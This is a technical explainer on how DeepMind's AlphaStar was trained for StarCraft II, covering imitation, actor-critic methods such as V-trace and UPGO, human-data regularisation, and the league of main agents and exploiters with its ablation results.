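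AlphaStar Final, the version after 44 days of league training, averaged about 6,050 MMR. That is about 2,350 points above AlphaStar Supervised, a gap at which the stronger side should win practically every game. The percentiles, 84 and 99.8, understate this gap. About 14,400 players ranked above AlphaStar Supervised, compared with about 180 above AlphaStar Final.

Mathieu and colleagues' ratings allow a rough division of the credit. They used an Elo scale on which the built-in bot has 1,000 points:

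| Version of AlphaStar | Elo |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 1,280 |
| After fine-tuning | 1,545 |
| Final | 2,968 |

By this measure, imitation and fine-tuning account for a little over a quarter of the final agent's lead over the bot, and league training for the rest. The exact share means little, because the bot is an arbitrary starting point and ratings become imprecise when one side wins nearly every game, but most of the improvement clearly came after imitation. Better ways of learning from the same kind of replays don't seem to change this much. The strongest agent that Mathieu and colleagues trained on human games alone reached 1,578, although it had the harder task of playing all three races with one network.

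The rating of AlphaStar Supervised measures only what imitation achieved by itself. The human games contributed more than that to the final agent, because league training started from the imitation networks. DeepMind also used z and a penalty for departing from human-like play to guide the agents throughout that training.

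## How did reinforcement learning improve on imitation?

The imitation networks had learned to predict a human player's next action, which is often not the action most likely to win. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to win by having it play many games against other agents in the training league.

### One result for a thousand decisions

The reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss came only at the end of the game. Many reinforcement-learning systems discount late rewards by multiplying them by a number just below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a win 1,000 decisions away would count for only 0.00004. Vinyals and colleagues used no discount, because the goal was to win, however long it took. But training then faced the full credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier decisions led to the result.

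The experience was also slightly out of date. For each agent in training, DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once. Programs called actors played these games and sent recorded stretches of play, or trajectories, to a central learner that adjusted the agent's weights. The learner processed about 50,000 decisions a second and used each trajectory twice, while the actors fetched the new weights only every ten seconds. The learner was therefore always training the current policy on games an older version had played. This is called off-policy learning, and it needs care because the older version chose some orders more or less often than the current one would.

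### The actor and the critic

AlphaStar uses a form of actor-critic learning. The actor is the policy, which chooses the orders. The critic is the value function V(s, z), which estimates the final result from the current situation. An estimate of 0 means an even game, and 0.5 means a 75 percent chance of winning if draws are ignored.

For each order in a trajectory, training compares the critic's estimate with a return G, a measure of how things went afterwards. It then changes the policy's weights in this direction:

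(G − V(s, z)) ∇ log π(a | s, z)

The second factor is the change in the weights that makes order a more likely. The first factor, called the advantage, determines the size of that change and whether it is applied or reversed. Suppose G is the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent wins from a position that the critic valued at 0.6, the advantage is +0.4, and the order becomes a little more likely. If it loses from there, the advantage is −1.6, and the order becomes much less likely.

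Without the critic, every order in a won game would get the same credit, including orders given after the game was already decided. David Choi of DeepMind explains that subtracting the critic's estimate makes the updates less noisy. The subtraction does not change their average direction.

AlphaStar computes the return G with TD(λ) to train the value function, and with V-trace and the upgoing policy update (UPGO) to train the policy.

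### TD(λ): training the critic

One way to train a value function is to wait for the end of the game and move every estimate towards the result. This is accurate on average but very noisy, because a good position in the third minute can still lead to a loss in the tenth. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead moves each estimate towards the next one. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 within a few seconds, the first figure was probably too low. TD learning is less noisy, but one wrong estimate can distort another.

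TD(λ) mixes the two, using a number λ between 0 and 1:

G(t) = r(t) + (1 − λ) V(s(t+1), z) + λ G(t+1)

Here r(t) is the reward after decision t, which is zero until the end of the game. With λ = 0, the target is the next estimate, and with λ = 1 it is the final result. The best value is usually in between. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same kind of setting in small games with hidden information. In one game, four of five algorithms were hardest to exploit at λ = 0.9, though only slightly harder than at λ = 1.

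### V-trace: correcting for old experience

V-trace weights each order by how likely the current policy would be to give it, compared with the older policy that actually gave it:

ρ = min(π(a | s, z) / π′(a | s, z), 1)

In this formula, π is the current policy and π′ is the older one. If the older policy gave an order a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.1, then ρ is 0.5 and the order gets half weight. If the current policy gives it 0.4, V-trace clips the ratio from 2 to 1. Without this clipping, a few orders with huge ratios could dominate an update.

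V-trace also sets how much a later event affects the credit for an earlier order. It does this by multiplying the clipped ratios of all the orders in between. The further the two policies have drifted apart, the weaker the later event is as evidence of what the current policy would have achieved.

This works badly in StarCraft II because an order has many parts. If the current policy gives each of the five fields in an order 0.9 times its former probability, the ratio for the whole order is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. After ten such orders, the product of the ratios is 0.005, so later events barely affect the credit for the first order. Ten orders take only a few seconds of play, and clipping prevents ratios above 1 from making up for the loss.

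Much of this drift also makes practically no difference to play. The older policy may have sent an army to one point on the map, while the current policy prefers the point next to it. The result would be practically the same, but the formula treats the two orders as different. Even versions of the policy that play in nearly the same way will rarely choose identical full orders for long.

To deal with this in the policy update, Vinyals and colleagues kept V-trace but treated the action type, the delay and the remaining fields as independent, and updated each part separately. A mismatch in the exact target therefore no longer stops the agent from learning whether attacking was a good idea. The correction is only approximate, because the fields are not independent and the best target depends on the action type.

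Vinyals and colleagues trained the value function with plain TD(λ), without the off-policy correction. The value estimates therefore partly reflect how well older versions of the agent would do. The researchers accepted this bias to reduce noise. With actors only seconds behind the learner, the bias is probably small.

### UPGO: learning from the good parts of a game

A player can make many good decisions and then lose because of one bad one. If training uses the final result as the return, it discourages the good decisions too. UPGO follows the game forward only as long as the agent's decisions turn out at least as well as the critic expected. At the first worse one, it stops and uses the critic's estimate:

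G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1), if Q(s(t+1), a(t+1), z) ≥ V(s(t+1), z)
G(t) = r(t) + V(s(t+1), z), otherwise

Q is the estimated value of an order in a given situation. Learning Q for 10²⁶ possible orders would be very hard, so Vinyals and colleagues estimated it by looking one step ahead, with Q(s(t), a(t), z) = r(t) + V(s(t+1), z). An order counts as good if the critic's estimate does not fall after it. UPGO then changes the policy in the direction ρ (G − V) ∇ log π, where ρ is the clipped ratio described above.

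In an invented example, the agent makes only four decisions and loses the game. It scouts, builds the right defence, marches into an ambush, and fights on when it should retreat. For simplicity, ρ is 1 throughout.

| Decision | Estimate before | Estimate or result after | UPGO return | UPGO advantage | Advantage from final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scout | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
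| 2. Build defence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| 3. March into ambush | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| 4. Fight on | −0.4 | −1 (loss) | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The calculation runs backwards from the end:

- **Decision 4** is the last, so its return is the final reward, −1.
- **Decision 3** comes before a bad decision, because fighting on lowered the expected result from −0.4 to −1. UPGO cuts the return off here and uses the estimate before decision 4, which is −0.4.
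- **Decision 2** also comes before a bad decision, the march. Its return is the estimate before the march, 0.5.
- **Decision 1** comes before a good decision, so UPGO passes the return of decision 2 back unchanged, and it is also 0.5.

UPGO makes scouting and building the defence more likely even though the agent lost. Using the final result as the return would make all four decisions less likely.

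UPGO overrates mistakes that the agent can repair. If a brilliant fourth decision had won the game, the march into the ambush would have had a return of 1 and an advantage of +0.5, so UPGO would have encouraged it. Training on the final result would also have encouraged the march in that game, but it would have discouraged the march more strongly than UPGO in the games that the agent went on to lose. V-trace updates the same policy alongside UPGO, which should limit the harm from overrating these mistakes.

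UPGO resembles an earlier method, self-imitation learning. Yekun explains that self-imitation learning trains an agent to copy only those of its own past decisions that led to a better return than the critic had predicted. UPGO can also learn from a good stretch within a bad game.

### Why did the critic receive the opponent's observations?

The fog of war makes it much harder for the critic to predict who will win. Suppose an agent has a strong army and its opponent is secretly building Dark Templar. If the critic has only the agent's observations, it may predict a win. When the Dark Templar arrive and the agent loses, training makes the agent less likely to repeat its recent orders, although they may have been the best ones available.

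Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave the value function the observations of both players during training. It could then predict a worse result as soon as the Dark Templar appeared in the opponent's observations, so training would penalize the agent's later orders less. According to Yekun, the value function also received running scores, such as the resources collected and the time that production buildings had stood idle.

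During training, the value function received the opponent's observations, which improved the feedback used to train the policy. The policy itself never received them, so AlphaStar had no hidden information in its games against people and still had to scout. Because the value function plays no part in choosing orders, DeepMind could leave it out completely when the agent played on the ladder.

### How much did the learning rules matter?

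Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in ablations, experiments that remove or add one component at a time. They used a much simpler setup than the full training, with one map (Kairos Junction), only Protoss against Protoss, and at most 10¹⁰ steps. At the learner's usual speed, that many steps take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full training.

For the learning rules, they also kept the opponents fixed, so that changes in the opponents could not affect the comparison. Each new agent trained against an equal mixture of ten early league exploiters, agents that specialise in finding weaknesses. The average win rates were:

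| Learning method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| V-trace | 49% |
| V-trace + TD(λ) | 73% |
| V-trace + TD(λ) + UPGO | 82% |
| All three, but without the opponent's observations | 22% |

Training the critic with TD(λ) added 24 points, which supports the argument that off-policy correction does more harm than good in critic training. UPGO added another nine points.

Giving the critic the opponent's observations made the largest difference by far, though this may partly reflect the choice of opponents. In each game, the agent faced one of ten specialists, and the result probably depended heavily on which one. A critic with the opponent's observations could identify the specialist early, while a critic without them had to wait for the agent to scout. The gap might be smaller if the opponents were more similar to each other. The experiment also measures only how well an agent learns to beat ten known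 opponents, not how well it would do against new ones.

### How did human games keep steering the agent?

Better learning rules can only improve strategies that an agent tries, and DeepMind describes how an agent can stop trying the ones it learned from people. Plain reinforcement learning concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve. The agent then practises the others less, which makes them seem even worse, until it abandons them. A strategy that needs many correct steps, such as the Banshee attack, would be among the first it abandons.

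AlphaStar's training used two methods to prevent this. The first was a penalty whenever the agent's probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. The penalty was the KL divergence, which had also served as the loss in the imitation stage. For two probability distributions p and q, it is:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over all options a. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the imitation network builds ground units, defences and aircraft with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the current agent has shifted to 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01. With the imitation network as p, the divergence is 0.19. The neglected aircraft alone contribute 0.23, which exceeds the total because the ground units contribute a negative amount. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.12, so the order matters, but the agent incurs a penalty for moving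 away from human play either way.

The penalty for departing from human play is one weighted term in the training loss, so the agent can still adopt new strategies if they win enough games. But an agent that abandons aircraft for no good reason incurs the penalty at every decision.

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a small independent project that trained StarCraft II agents in three ways against the built-in opponents. The agent trained without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy of the three, presumably for that reason. This is a single agent with little training, so it only illustrates what can happen without the penalty.

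The second method used z, the summary of a human player's opening and units. In some games, the main agents received a z drawn at random from the human replays, along with pseudo-rewards for following it. These are extra rewards for something other than winning. Vinyals and colleagues measured how closely an agent had followed z with two kinds of distance:

- **Edit distance**, for the build order, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into another. Suppose that z begins with Probe, Probe, Pylon, Probe, Gateway, and the agent builds Probe, Pylon, Probe, Gateway, Probe. The edit distance is 2, because deleting the first Probe and adding one at the end gives the agent's list. A comparison position by position would find four differences, although the agent only built one Probe too late.
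- **Hamming distance**, for the cumulative statistics, is the number of entries that differ between two lists of equal length. If z includes a Dark Shrine and Dark Templar but the agent builds a Stargate and Void Rays instead, four entries differ, and the distance is 4.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25 percent. If it had always been active, the agent might have learned to finish a planned opening even while an early attack was destroying its base. Each type also had its own value function, so the critic estimated the chance of winning separately from how well the agent would follow the plan. In other games the agent received no z, just as it later received none on the ladder.

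Training also included a standard entropy term, which rewards an agent for spreading its probability across several options. This term is unrelated to human play, but it too keeps the agent trying different things. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows its effect in other two-player games, where agents trained without it soon played almost deterministically.

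### What happened without human data?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the uses of human data in the same simplified setup, but with agents that trained against current and past versions of themselves. They rated the results on an Elo scale that gives 0 points to a bot that never acts. (The numbers are not comparable with Mathieu and colleagues' ratings, which use a different zero point.)

| Agent | Elo |
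|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| *Built-in Very Easy bot* | *418* |
| *Built-in Elite bot* | *603* |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| + KL penalty | 1,400 |
| + z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's Very Easy bot. Starting from the imitation network raised its rating by 871 points, the largest gain in the comparison.

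But reinforcement learning added little by itself. The agent that started from imitation and trained without the KL penalty was only 84 points better than the imitation network, which means it would win less than 60 percent of games between them. Adding the penalty raised the improvement over imitation to 464 points, and adding z as well raised it to 604. The human games therefore remained useful long after imitation, making reinforcement learning much more effective, probably because the agent spent its time on sensible strategies.

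These experiments were too short to show that learning from scratch is impossible. An agent without human data has to discover how to mine, build and fight before it can learn any strategy, and two days may not be enough. The test opponents also came from training that had started with human games, which may have favoured agents with a similar background. But such an advantage can't explain a rating below the Very Easy bot. DeepMind also wrote that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a strong training league.

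### Was AlphaStar self-taught?

Like the original AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaStar began by imitating people and then improved by playing. AlphaZero, in contrast, began with random moves and the rules of the game and never used human games. AlphaStar's training kept using human data to the end, through the KL penalty and z. People also had to decide what z should contain, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this took knowledge of StarCraft.

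The agents started with human strategies, and the KL penalty drew them back towards human play throughout training. DeepMind's blog post may therefore confuse readers when it says that the training league learns all its complex strategy "in an end-to-end, fully automated fashion". This is true in the sense that nobody programmed strategies or corrected the agents during training.

AlphaStar did far more than copy its human examples. It gained most of its strength from games between agents, in which no person judged whether an order was good. The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who advised DeepMind, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own". The opinion of a player at that level is better evidence of originality than any rating, though Schwimer's comment appeared in DeepMind's own announcement.

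Relying on human games also limits where the method can be used. Vinyals and colleagues note that the imitation stage needs many human demonstrations. StarCraft II had almost a million suitable replays, but many practical problems have no such record.

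## How did the training league work, and why was plain self-play not enough?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better at beating the opponents it meets, so the choice of opponents matters a great deal. The simplest choice is self-play against the agent's own latest version. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, give its main advantage as letting the agent keep improving without outside opponents or recorded games. Self-play was enough for AlphaZero in chess and Go. But in StarCraft II, an agent that learns to beat its latest version may forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind designed the training league to prevent this and to expose weaknesses that self-play would miss.

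### How self-play goes in circles

An agent trained by self-play can get stuck in a cycle, which DeepMind calls "chasing its tail". For example, if an agent learning rock-paper-scissors currently prefers rock, the next version learns to beat it by playing paper. The version after that plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first.

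The table gives the row player's result, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the third, so the only strategy an opponent can't exploit is the Nash equilibrium, which is to choose among all three at random with equal probability.

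*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies transitivity as the assumption behind self-play, meaning that if B beats A and C beats B, then C should also beat A. Many small improvements add up to a large one if this assumption holds, but can produce no overall improvement if it doesn't.

StarCraft II rewards general skill, but it also has strategies that beat each other in a circle. Almost any strategy will beat a beginner if the player runs an economy well. In DeepMind's example of a circle, which uses three Protoss units, Immortals normally beat Stalkers, Void Rays fly out of the Immortals' reach, and Stalkers can shoot Void Rays down. If every recent version of an agent builds only ground units, self-play gives the agent no practice against aircraft, and it may forget how to fight them.

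### Why did self-play work for chess and Go?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), whose lead author had also worked on AlphaStar, offers an explanation. It pictures all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. A strategy's height is its general skill, and the top's width at that height is the number of strategies that beat one another in circles. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to play superbly.

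A program that starts at a high skill level therefore faces fewer cycles of strategies that beat one another. Searching through possible moves before playing can bring a program to that level, and so can imitating people. AlphaZero searched, while AlphaStar relied on imitation and chose its orders without search. On this account, AlphaStar had to get through skill levels with more of these cycles, so it needed a more elaborate way of choosing opponents.

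Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that StarCraft contains enormous circles of strategies. In their construction, each player spends ten minutes signalling an identity number through small, harmless movements. A table then determines which player lets the other win, and it can contain any pattern, including one giant circle. At 60 signals a second, each player can send 36,000 bits, which allows a circle of at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ strategies. StarCraft II advances only 22.4 steps a second, but the number would still be huge. No person would play like this, so the proof is weak evidence about circles among sensible strategies, which are the ones that matter in practice.

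A simplified model helps explain why an agent should train against many opponents. In this model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Strategies can beat one another in a circle only within a layer. If rock, paper and scissors make up one layer, an agent that has to beat only rock can choose paper and stay in that layer. None of the three beats all three, so an agent that has to beat them all must find a strategy in a higher layer. In general, the set of opponents needs to be at least as large as the layer to force the agent out of it.

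Researchers tested how group size affects progress in small board games such as Connect Four, using about 1,000 programs for each game. They started with a group of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. In every game, small groups cycled through the same strategies, while groups above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

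### Fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play is the classic way to keep self-play from going in circles. Each new version trains against all past versions equally. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first version plays rock and the second plays paper. The third then faces rock half the time and paper half the time. Scissors would win half of its games and lose the other half, but paper would win half and draw the rest, so the third version also plays paper. Scissors becomes the best choice only once enough past versions play paper. Each version still plays a single move, but the mix of moves across all versions approaches one third of each. In other two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of past versions also converges to a Nash equilibrium.

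This is wasteful when training lasts for weeks, because most past versions are then far weaker than the current agent, which learns almost nothing by beating them again. An equal mixture also gives the agent little incentive to fix a weakness against a single opponent. If it has 800 past opponents and loses every game to one of them, its average win rate falls by only an eighth of a percentage point. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

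### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose past opponents according to how difficult they were, a method they call prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). Agent A meets frozen opponent B with this probability:

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

The sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The function f turns a win rate x into a weight, and AlphaStar's training used two versions of it:

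f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p
f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The positive number p controls how strongly the first version favours difficult opponents. The paper's formula doesn't specify its value. An open-source reimplementation, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, squares the term, so p is 2 there.

Suppose that an agent has three past opponents and beats them in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. It would then divide its games as follows:

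| Agent's win rate | Fictitious self-play | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first weighting gives the three opponents weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71 percent, of the games. The second gives them weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16.

The first weighting, (1 − x)^p, was the default. It gives no games to an opponent that the agent always beats, and most games to the opponents that beat the agent. PFSP therefore requires the agent to do reasonably well against everyone, whereas under fictitious self-play a high average win rate is enough, even if one opponent beats the agent almost every time.

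But an agent also learns little from an opponent it can't beat. If it gets −1 in every game, the results don't show which of its orders were better. The second weighting, x(1 − x), is highest when the win rate x is 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 percent, so the agent mostly plays opponents of about its own strength. Vinyals and colleagues used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

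All of this required up-to-date win rates between every agent in training and every frozen one. A central coordinator program kept these rates in a table and assigned the matches, and separate evaluator programs played extra games to fill in the table.

### The three types of agent

PFSP can only choose from existing opponents, so it can't prepare an agent for an attack that no agent in the league has tried. DeepMind compares its solution to practising with friends, where a good training partner concentrates on the player's flaws rather than trying to beat every possible opponent.

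The league trained 12 agents at once, four for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. As in the earlier league, the system froze copies of them from time to time to serve as opponents. The three types differ in whom they play, when the system copies them, and whether they start over from the imitation network afterwards:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
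|---|---|---|---|
| Number in training | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and frozen agents of all types | Main agents, current or past | Frozen agents of all types |
| Copied when they | reach 2 billion steps | beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or reach 4 billion steps | beat everyone in the league in over 70% of games, or reach 2 billion steps |
| Start over after a copy | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

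DeepMind later tested the **main agents** on people. These agents played 35 percent of their games in self-play against the current main agents, including those of the other two races. Another 50 percent were PFSP games against all agents frozen so far. The last 15 percent were against past main exploiters that could still beat them and old main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, these games were also self-play.

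DI-engine's code shows one way to define the special cases. It first checks for a past main exploiter that the main agent beats in fewer than 30 percent of games. If there is none, it checks for a past main agent that the current one beats in fewer than 70 percent of games.

**Main exploiters** search for weaknesses in the main agents. A new one starts with only the skill of the imitation network, so it would lose nearly every game against a well-trained main agent. While it wins fewer than 20 percent of those games, it spends half of its time playing older main agents, chosen with the x(1 − x) weighting, so that it can improve gradually.

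**League exploiters** search for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. They train by PFSP against all the frozen agents, and no main exploiter trains against them. Such a strategy may be easy to beat once another agent learns to counter it.

Resetting an exploiter erases what it has learned, but the frozen copy preserves its old strategy, and a fresh start gives it a chance to find a different one. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II league, infers from the reset rules that exploiters could catch up with the main agents within one training period. This is plausible because an exploiter needs only one strategy that works against particular opponents, while a main agent has to be ready for any strategy. *TStarBot-X* also notes that only the main agents used z, the summary of a human opening, so the exploiters had to get their variety in other ways.

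*AlphaExploitem* (2026) applies the same idea to poker. It describes an agent that trains against a league of strong opponents, a buffer of its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. Experts designed the flawed players by hand, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters discovered their strategies through training.

### From exploit to repair

*Minimax Exploiter* (2023), a paper on training exploiters with less data, describes the cycle that connects the agents. An exploiter finds a weakness in the main agent and joins its pool of opponents, which forces the main agent to correct the weakness. The weights drive this cycle.

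If the main agents start to build too little early defence, a Protoss player could punish them with a cannon rush, which means secretly building gun emplacements next to the opponent's base in the first few minutes.

1. **Start.** A new Protoss main exploiter begins as an imitation network. It has learned from human games that cannon rushes exist, but carries them out badly.
2. **Discovery.** In practice games against older main agents, the rushes win more often than other openings. Reinforcement learning makes them more frequent and more precise, until the exploiter beats all three current main agents in over 70 percent of games.
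3. **Freezing.** The system adds a frozen copy to the league and resets the exploiter.
4. **Pressure.** The Protoss main agent now wins only 20 percent of its games against this copy. Suppose that it wins 90 percent against each of 500 other frozen agents. With the (1 − x)² weighting, the copy has a weight of 0.64 and the others have 5 between them, so the copy gets 11 percent of the PFSP games. Under fictitious self-play, it would get 0.2 percent. It also appears in the 15 percent of games set aside for special cases.
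5. **Repair.** The main agent learns to scout for the cannons and to attack them with its workers before they are finished. When its win rate against the copy reaches 50 percent, the copy's share of PFSP games falls to 5 percent. At 90 percent, its share is 0.2 percent, the same as anyone else's.

The copy stays in the league. If the main agent later forgets the defence, its win rate against the copy drops and the copy's share of its matches rises again. The reset exploiter has to look for another weakness, because the cannon rush no longer works.

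All of this depends on an exploiter finding the weakness within its time limit in the first place.

### How large was the league?

Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Half of an agent's TPUs ran the network during games, and the other half updated its weights. The game ran on about 150 ordinary processors per agent, each with 28 cores. In total, the league used 384 TPUs and some 50,000 processor cores, with 192,000 games in progress at any moment.

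Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, which never played a person, so they used three quarters of the training computation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names the extra computation as the main drawback of using three types of agent, and the need for it became a serious obstacle for groups with less hardware.

At about 50,000 steps a second, each agent took 11 hours to process two billion steps and processed about 190 billion over the 44 days. By the end, the league contained almost 900 frozen agents. The step limits alone would have produced about 920, with a copy of each main agent and league exploiter roughly every 12 hours and a copy of each main exploiter once a day. The 70 percent rule can therefore rarely have ended an exploiter's training period early.

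### Four ways of choosing opponents

DeepMind tested the parts of the league in the same simplified setup as its other reinforcement-learning experiments, which limited training to ten billion steps, or about two days. The first comparison used no exploiters and varied only the choice of opponents. Elo measures the agents' strength against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over the course of training:

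| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play scored only 21 Elo points below the mixture DeepMind chose. But at least one past version of the self-play agent typically beat it more than half the time, which is the kind of forgetting that rock-paper-scissors illustrates.

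The two measures can disagree so much because Elo reflects average results. An agent could lose every game to one of the 57 test agents and still get a high rating by beating the other 56. Ladder ratings have the same limitation. DeepMind never entered an agent trained by self-play alone on the ladder, so it's unclear how much lower such an agent would have ranked.

Agents that played only past versions forgot little but were much weaker, presumably because they spent too much time on opponents they had outgrown. PFSP reduced this problem but did not remove it, gaining 130 points over fictitious self-play. Combining PFSP with self-play gave the agents a strong current opponent and regular games against old ones. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, since a two-day limit hurts slow learners most.

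### What did the exploiters add?

The second comparison started with the half-and-half mixture and added the exploiters:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Each of two leagues may choose any mixture of its agents, and both choose the one that is hardest to exploit. If P is the table of win probabilities between their agents, and p and q are the two mixtures, the result is:

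pᵀ P q

The measure is the first league's expected win rate against the other league. A league does badly if all its agents share a weakness, because the other league can then choose an agent that exploits it. Adding exploiters made the league as a whole much harder to exploit. The exact percentages depend on the opposing league, but the differences are large.

They also made the main agents stronger. The full league's main agent was 284 Elo points ahead of the one trained without exploiters. That corresponds to winning between two thirds and three quarters of the games between them. (The paper gives its rating formula in two forms that don't quite agree.)

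These gains may overstate the benefit of exploiters for two reasons. Twenty of the 57 test agents were league exploiters from the full training run, so an agent that had practised against league exploiters may have already faced similar opponents. If the limit of ten billion steps applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters also used more computation in total. The comparison shows that adding exploiters helped, but not that they were a better use of the hardware than, say, training the main agents for longer.

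### Strategies the league had not trained against

A fairer test uses opponents from outside the league. Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents without exploiters, each with a fixed z for a strategy that people had picked as interesting, such as a cannon rush or early aircraft. They then played the main agents against these validation agents at different points in the 44 days.

The share of these strategies that the main agents could beat rose steadily. (The caption in *Nature* describes the reverse, an increase in the share of validation agents that beat the main agents. This must be a mistake, because the axis label and the main text both describe an improvement.) The main agents had never played these opponents, so the improvement is good evidence that they had learned more than how to beat particular league members.

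The validation agents had the same network design and were trained from the same human games. They could follow a human opening, but they couldn't study an opponent and invent a plan against it as a person can. All the internal tests had this limit, because agents played only other agents.

Vinyals and colleagues also found that the main exploiters became weaker over the course of training, and took this as a sign that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. This evidence is indirect because the ratings measured exploiters against the whole league, not just against the main agents they trained to beat. Each exploiter also had at most four billion steps, or about a day, before its next reset. As the main agents improved, that may have become too little time to find the remaining weaknesses.

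### Did the league itself go in circles?

After training, DeepMind played all the frozen agents against one another. Its analysis of the league used about 130 million games, or roughly 320 per pair of agents.

Vinyals and colleagues used the results to calculate the Nash distribution, the least exploitable mixture of agents, for each point in training. Most of the weight was on recent agents. If training had gone in circles, old agents would have kept returning to the mixture as their strategies became useful again. The 40th main agent entered the mixture when the system saved it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents beat it completely.

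They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, groups of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70 percent of games. Czarnecki and colleagues explain how to count such groups without checking them one by one. Their method uses a table A with a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 everywhere else. The diagonal of A³ gives the number of three-agent cycles that pass through each agent. The method does not generally work for longer cycles, because it also counts routes that visit the same agent twice.

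The league contained about 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this difference comes from the numbers of agents. If about 260 of the frozen agents were main agents, as the copying schedule suggests, there were about three million possible groups of three main agents and over 110 million groups of three with an exploiter. About one in 15,000 of the main-agent groups then formed a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the groups with an exploiter, which is still a difference of almost 400 times. Exploiters often beat one another in circles, while newer main agents beat older ones with few exceptions.

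The units they built differed in a similar way. Among the Protoss agents, exploiters moved quickly from one combination of units to another, while the main agents' armies changed more gradually. This matched DeepMind's intention that the exploiters would try many narrow strategies and the main agents would learn to cope with all of them.

Later studies by DeepMind researchers used the same table of results and found much the same order. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, grouped 888 of the agents by whom they beat and lost to. Three groups contained weak agents from early in training, and a fourth was mainly specialised exploiters. The other two were mostly league exploiters and main agents, with the main agents generally stronger. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023)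 arranged the 888 agents roughly by training time and broadly supported the spinning-top picture.

Czarnecki and colleagues warn against reading these patterns as facts about StarCraft II. The agents are a very uneven sample of possible strategies, because each new one trained to beat those that already existed. The earliest agents never trained against the later ones, so they look almost as if they were trying to lose. Some of the neat order from old to new therefore comes from the training method. But the order was not guaranteed, since agents trained by self-play alone often lost to their past versions.

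The order was also incomplete. When Omidshafiei and colleagues removed the three weakest groups and sorted the remaining agents again, most of them formed a series of increasingly strong groups. One agent did not fit the series and clearly beat several of the groups in it. Exploiters are supposed to become agents like this one, and its existence suggests that some of the league's strong agents still shared a weakness.

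## How was the 99.8 percent figure computed?

DeepMind had AlphaStar play people on the European ladder, estimated its rating from the results, and calculated the share of ranked players with a lower rating. The games took most of the summer of 2019 and did not go entirely as planned.

### The conditions of the trial

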